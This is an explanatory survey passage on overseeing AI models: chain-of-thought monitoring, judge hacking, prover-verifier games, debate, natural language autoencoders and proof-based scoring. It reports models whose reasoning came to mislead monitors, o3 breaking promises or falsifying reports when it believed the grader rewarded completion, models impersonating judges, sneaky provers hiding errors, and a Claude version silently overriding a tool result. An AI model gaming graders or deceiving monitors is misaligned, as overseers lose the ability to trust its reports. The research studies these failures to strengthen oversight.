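Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor scored a model's written reasoning throughout training, and the reasoning came to mislead the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to leave reasoning unscored, which is that training then favours whatever reasoning helps reach a good answer and never penalizes a model for writing down a bad intention, so the text tends to stay informative.

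Companies have not always managed to follow this advice. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can detect bad behaviour, though it expects a loss under enough pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos and also affected two earlier models.

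Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had shown that letting the graders see the reasoning made no measurable difference to their scores and that a general measure of monitorability stayed roughly constant. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

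The remaining concern is that training could remove rare statements that are evidence of a misaligned goal without changing the average monitorability score. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, this would have happened in 15 of every million training episodes (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The reviewer put the chance that training had removed statements in something like this way at roughly 3%.

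Even if seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict only 1% of the time, a rate OpenAI's measurements could not rule out, a run of ten trillion tokens would contain up to 1.5 billion affected tokens. Redwood Research also warns that hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. Training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and new models trained on older models' outputs may inherit their habits.

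### Models that side with the grader

A model that has learned to score well with one reward model may have learned a narrow habit, such as never mentioning an answer key, or a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

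The researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader's preference as fact but never show a model acting on it. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise the test and choose whatever the testers seem to want.

In early trials, a model told that one authority preferred a coding style often inferred that other authorities preferred it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two authorities opposing preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the opposite. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for a programming task.

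The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

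The gap measures the grader's pull relative to leadership's, since the documents reverse both preferences at once. Write b for the model's baseline tendency to break the promise, g for the grader's pull and d for leadership's, all in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the pulls simply add up, then

completion rewarded: b + g − d

honesty rewarded: b − g + d

The difference is 2(g − d), which is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. It could have grown because the model gave more weight to the grader or less to leadership.

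A larger experiment on coding style helps to decide between these. Højmark and colleagues compared the influence of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on arbitrary choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the others grew during training, including its advantage over the law, which presumably had little influence to lose. The gaps between the other three changed much less. This suggests that the grader's influence increased, at least on coding style.

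The method mostly gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. After Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests, the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main task sets.

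These experiments did not measure whether explanations were faithful, but they suggest that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. This is relevant to Ferreira and colleagues' result because such a model might admit using a forbidden key whenever it expects a check for admissions and stay silent otherwise. A good score on a faithfulness test would then be weak evidence that its unchecked explanations are faithful.

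In one transcript, the late version's written reasoning described its broken promise as "explicit deception", so a monitor reading it could have caught the deception. But the researchers chose that transcript because it was clear, and written reasoning is not always so open. They cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned.

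## Arguments trained against a judge that learns to resist them

A fixed reward model keeps the same weaknesses throughout training, so the model being trained has thousands of steps to find them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small Qwen models that solved school maths problems. The only reward was the verdict of a language model that judged each solution without seeing the reference answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, a half-billion-parameter model raised its acceptance rate from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy ended where it had started. The larger judge could still miss simple errors, and accepted one solution whose only mistake was the last step, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

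A better judge is therefore harder to fool, but the incentive to fool it remains. Researchers have also tried retraining the judge on the arguments that got past it, and having an opponent help the judge by looking for flaws in the arguments.

### One round of a prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried retraining the judge at OpenAI, with two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover solves grade-school maths problems and writes out its working. The verifier, typically a model with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, scores each solution. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

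In each round, the researchers first train the verifier, starting from its original weights, to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The training data mixes solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover, also from its original weights, against this new verifier. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in one role, and the training code shifts the verifier's scores for them so that the average is zero. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, the reward is its shifted score if its correctness fits the role, and the negative of that score otherwise.

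Suppose four solutions score 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the first is correct. Their rewards are 3, −1, −1 and −1 in the helpful role, and −3, 1, −1 and −1 in the sneaky role. The new prover's solutions, including the wrong ones that scored well, are then added to the training data for the next verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round works out Shawna's age correctly but then states that 5 × 9 is 36. One from the third round gets all its arithmetic right but multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes the father 75. A verifier that has learned to check arithmetic would catch the earlier solution but could miss the later one.

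### A sturdier verifier and a less accurate solver

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against them and counted the steps each prover needed to succeed. Provers generally needed more steps with each round of verifier training. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be beaten until the fourth round. The method failed at both extremes of verifier size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to incoherent solutions, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

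With a variant of the reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and a tiny classifier could tell them apart. A verifier trained on such data can score well by recognising the style, without learning to check the maths.

People found the results easier to check too. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover on correct answers alone, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from before training. After the full game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before training. In a pilot with ten people, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that the errors became harder for people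 to spot as well. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

The readable solutions were right less often, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The game achieved about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone.

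Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by training two models. The solver learns only to solve problems, and the translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. On another set of school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. The model in that version could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

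They call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's computation. Training would reward the translator even if it discarded the solver's reasoning and wrote a new derivation of the same number. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they distinguish legibility from explainability: a legible solution lets a reader check the answer, regardless of how the model reached it.

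### Debate and the error that neither side can find

The game also needs the right answers to its training problems, and nobody has an answer key for what a model's activations mean. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that needs only a judge. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

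Researchers could use debate to check an explanation of a model. Suppose a tool's explanation is that an activation contains a plan to end a line with "rabbit". A critic could reply that the model still writes "rabbit" after researchers erase that activation. The judge could check the critic's claim with one experiment, without understanding the rest of the network.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an argument simple enough for a person to judge can be too long even for an AI to write out. In recursive debate, one side therefore splits its claim into parts and the other picks a part to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check.

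Debate works only if the opponent can find the false part of an argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found the obfuscated arguments problem: a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate.

For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13. Anyone can find those by trial division. But if n is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, a similar test quickly shows that n is not prime, while no publicly known method can find the two primes in a practical time.

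A dishonest debater can claim that a large number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater splits that range into ten parts and asserts that each part contains no factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these assertions is false but has to guess which one, then guess again among ten smaller parts. If it takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can test, the chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

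The problem is already severe in an argument of 1,000 steps with one hidden error. Each round splits what remains into ten parts and the opponent picks one, so after three rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. An opponent who guesses reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,000, and the false argument wins the rest. The judge can't take the opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

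### Probabilities in place of a location

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the opponent to find the error. The prover still splits the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only assigns each part a probability. The prover then chooses which part to examine next and states whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. Intermediate rounds measure this error by comparing the estimator's new probabilities with its earlier ones, and the last round measures it by comparing the estimator's probabilities with a human verdict.

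In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can assume that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. The whole argument then has probability 0, while each step has probability 99.9%. If the prover picks a step and bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

The prover can't profit from an error that it can't locate either, so hiding one no longer pays.

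The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument of 1,000 steps from the incorrect one, so it rejects both. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities for the correct argument's steps, and each probability is so close to the truth that exposing the error earns almost no reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if changing each part with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A chain that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. Their example of a stable claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 of 300 studies do, removing the majority means overturning 50 of those 200. If the doubt is spread evenly, each positive study has a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. An estimator that wrongly assigns so much doubt to good studies is easy to expose.

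The honest prover must also be able to answer every question that the splitting can produce. On questions that meet both conditions, the theorem guarantees it an average payoff of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

after d rounds of splitting, whatever the estimator does. By contrast, for any prover that answers a share a of questions correctly, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

a / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

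where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover earns at least 0.0039. A prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.0023 plus η, so honesty pays better if η is below about 0.0016. The upper limit does not depend on stability, which means that an unstable argument can cost an honest prover the debate but can't make dishonesty profitable.

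The guarantee requires an estimator whose computation grows with 8 to the power q, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof builds this estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training would find one. The result concerns average payoffs, so the judge can still get individual questions wrong. The proof also treats the human verdict in the last round as the truth.

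The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in a revision dated July 2026.

### Debate as a training reward

The theorem describes an ideal game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in practice by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths. A smaller, frozen Gemini model judged the answers. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the trained model also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

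Without a critic, reward rose while accuracy declined. The model learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments inserted into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With a critic, the model did not do this, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
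| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, since a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Slower training may partly explain why the accuracy lasted, because debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. But preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning.

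The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost all problems, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

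Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. Its default prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. That critic improved slowly, although a similar model learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately. Knowing where a solution fails was evidently easier than persuading this judge that it does.

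Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. They think that without limits on the debaters, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge by default.

### Judges who ignore or misuse the critic

A critic can help only if the judge uses it well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them. They scored how well each judge told right answers from wrong ones, giving both kinds equal weight. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two.

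In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement had no measurable benefit.

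In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a single adviser who argued for one of the statements.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
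|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for a training reward, since random guessing would be right half the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own statistical test doesn't support that claim (p = 1.0). The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance (p = 0.068).

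*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit for people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. In the same study, language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates better than the people did, at 78.5% against 70.1%. Whether a model is a better judge than a person seems to depend heavily on the question and the model.

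### Between a grader and a proof checker

A trained verifier is harder to fool than a fixed grader, but it isn't guaranteed to reject every wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues could measure how many steps their attacks needed, but they couldn't rule out attacks they hadn't tried. They prove that the verifier accepts no wrong solution at an ideal equilibrium of the game. However, the proof allows the prover to be any function, and nothing guarantees that training real networks reaches such an equilibrium. By contrast, a sound proof checker rejects every false proof from the start, however long someone has searched for one that would pass.

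Recursive debate resembles formal checking in that the judge only has to assess one small step. But a proof checker examines every step, whereas a debate examines one path and relies on the players' incentives to guard against errors elsewhere. A false explanation can still win if the judge is wrong about the step it assesses, or if the critic is too weak to steer the debate towards the error. However, debate can handle claims that nobody knows how to state formally, which currently include most descriptions of what a model is thinking.

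Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining prover-estimator debate with formal proofs. This kind of debate handles mathematical proofs badly because they are long chains in which a single false step can ruin the conclusion. Debaters could be required to prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and leave the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence to the estimator.

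## Descriptions of activations trained by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which score descriptions of activations without the judge that training by debate needs. A second model reads a description and tries to rebuild the activation from it, and the description scores higher the closer the match. Unlike an explanation graded by people, a description can't raise its score by sounding convincing, but it doesn't have to be true to score well.

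### From activation to text and back

An NLA contains two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs an activation. If h is the original activation, z the text and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

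Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. If an activation h is (1, 0) and its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with a reward that rises as the error falls. They report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

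When both models started as plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in its prompt. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. This brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting style.

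### Changing the rhyme

The "rabbit" couplet shows how researchers can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description of the planned rhyme, written for the line break before the second line, and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

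Adding a direction that encodes "mouse" might make that word more likely even if Claude had planned nothing. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which a prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward and Claude almost always gave an even number, although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, steered Claude with the difference, and got odd numbers much more often. The behaviour is fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

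These experiments test one claim in a description and leave the rest unchecked. The text that mentioned the rabbit also contained the invented quotation about a white jacket.

### Private codes and free details

Suppose all activations come from texts about either dogs or bread. The verbalizer could write "bread" whenever the text is about dogs and "dogs" whenever it is about bread. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the error would be zero and every description would be false. Only the starting summaries and the KL penalty favour the true convention over the swapped one, because the objective does not distinguish between them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out more generally that the round trip tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

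Invented details can arise even without a code. A false name leaves the reconstruction error unchanged if the reconstructor doesn't use it, and may even reduce the error if it does. In one case, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage never mentioned. The false name still conveys the country, the period and the type of document in three words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, which fits this explanation.

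They also looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. Some early runs without the starting summaries had produced garbled text while reconstruction improved, so the summaries are an important safeguard. But these tests detect only codes that depend on exact wording, so they would miss the swap between dogs and bread, which would survive translation into French.

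In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested for such a swap by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. The experiment used small networks and texts built from templates, so every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the original pair came to rely on false statements. With the independent reconstructor, the share of coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Joint training can therefore produce private codes in toy networks. It is still unknown whether the NLAs for Claude contain any, because paraphrasing could have missed them.

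In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an NLA for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false starting summaries. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims fitted the source text. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word correctly, which probably helped a great deal. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last word, reached 67%.

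Zhang and Turner also added a sentence to every starting summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, so a sentence that never varies wastes space that the verbalizer could use to tell activations apart. The training therefore removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it doesn't test whether the remaining text is true.

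### How much of the text is false

The text that Claude was reading supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about theme, 28% of its claims about names and other entities, and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the descriptions became less well written. They advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true.

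Other researchers found that invented claims became more common with training. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more informative, so a reader could answer more questions from them but had less reason to trust each sentence. These findings could differ from Anthropic's because the open models are much smaller than Opus 4.6 or because the studies used different judges.

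Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, a true statement that Claude plans to rhyme on "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared in the text.

They trace part of the problem to the objective. For activations of length 1, the average error of the best possible reconstruction is

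2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The error stays at 2, so the verbalizer earns nothing for this true information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps to remove the noise, so "horizontal" does earn something. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% without making the descriptions less informative overall.

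A description can also score highly even when its details have little effect on reconstruction. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, since the test missed most cases in which a topic was known to be present. Dingeto then tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction. The reward rose because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange sentences in a way that increased it, but a separate check showed no improvement.

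*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor could pick out a true description. It picked the right description over one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. But it picked the original over a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60% of the time, with a standard error of 7 points. This test counts the NLA's own text as true. Since many claims in such texts are false, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50% however good the reconstructor was.

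The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports fewer invented names in one Qwen model after a reward was added for names that exactly match the source text. However, the source text can't confirm claims about what a model is planning, which are the claims auditors most want to check.

### Tests on Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little, as when the Opus NLA rose from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The Opus NLA explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tasks, so reconstruction is a doubtful basis for comparing NLAs across models. A language model that only read the original text would probably do well too, so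 these tasks don't show whether an NLA can reveal anything hidden.

The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release is better evidence. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language.

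In another case, Claude used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output, confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception when Claude gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as Claude noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, but the graphs don't show whether that interpretation is right.

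The NLA's descriptions also suggested that Claude often recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so to check these rates the researchers steered its activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and separately made the prompts more realistic. The rates mostly moved as expected.

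The exact percentages mean less. A transcript counts if any one of 50 sampled descriptions refers to a test. If only 0.1% of descriptions did so by mistake, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

One description that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format", which may show only that the problem looked familiar.

The automated auditing benchmark has a known answer because researchers trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed biases in reward models and conceal this motive. The model had learned about the biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, from documents about an invented Oxford study. An AI agent, the auditor, had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting these documented biases. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, and auditors without one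 succeeded in fewer than 3%.

Even with an NLA, most audits failed, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. The results also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have favoured the NLA. Still, the benchmark tests whether the motive an auditor reports is real, which reconstruction does not test.

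### Readable features in random networks

Researchers can also put pressure on explanations by choosing the explanation method with the best score. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation x from a long list of features f, most of them zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives a standard objective in its 2025 account of these tools:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|f|

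where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. To score a feature's readability, a language model describes it from examples and then predicts which new texts will activate it. The more predictions are right, the higher the score. Sparse replacement networks also rely on features that people can read.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of scoring to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It also scored copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A control kept the trained weights but replaced the numbers representing each input word with fresh random ones every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

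A random network still processes the same word in a consistent way, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday". That feature's activity is easy to describe and predict, but it reflects nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, a difference that the readability score did not capture.

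Suppose one method finds only single-word features, with an average score of 0.95. Another finds the same number of single-word features with the same average, plus an equal number of abstract features that score 0.75, so its overall average is 0.85. A researcher who chooses the method with the higher average discards every abstract feature, and so Goodharts the score through selection, even though nothing was trained on it.

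Scores for trained and random networks overlapped less in smaller models, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend always scoring a random network for comparison, which would reveal when a method's high score comes from single words. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

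Explanations can also be scored by how well they help predict the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) edits prompts automatically and tests whether an explanation helps an AI agent predict how the model's answer will change. An invented detail can help a reconstructor, but it would help with these predictions only if it also carried information about what the model will do.

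## Proofs that bound a model's accuracy from its mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score explanations of how a model works by what they help to prove, instead of by reconstruction. They turn an explanation into a procedure that computes a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The explanation scores well if that minimum is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation.

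The accounts come from mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow.

### From a mechanism to a guaranteed minimum

Write s(M) for the accuracy of a model M, averaged over all the inputs of interest. Write C for the procedure, which reads the model's weights and outputs a number. The researchers first prove a theorem about C:

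C(M′) ≤ s(M′) for every model M′ of the same architecture

They then run C on the model they care about. If C outputs 0.95, the theorem guarantees that the model's accuracy is at least 95%. The whole proof consists of the argument for the theorem and a record of the run. The record is much longer, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

Two procedures satisfy the theorem without any understanding of the model. One runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers. This gives an exact bound, but most models have too many possible inputs for it to be practical. The other always outputs 0 as the lower bound, which is valid and quick to compute but useless. An explanation of the mechanism is useful if it leads to a tighter bound than other proofs of the same length, or to the same bound with a shorter proof.

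### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the component that sets how much each number in the sequence contributes to the answer. The models started from different random starting points and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

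All the models worked in much the same way. The attention circuit gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The output circuit then raises the model's score for each number according to its weight. In the sequence 12, 50, 30, 7, the 50 gets tens of billions of times as much weight as the 30, so the model answers 50. In the sequence 12, 50, 49, 7, the 50 gets only about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so sequences are harder for the model when their largest numbers are close together.

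The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the model on all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 140 trillion operations, or about 8 million per sequence. That looks too high for such a small model, but even a hundredth of the total would be far more than the other proofs need.

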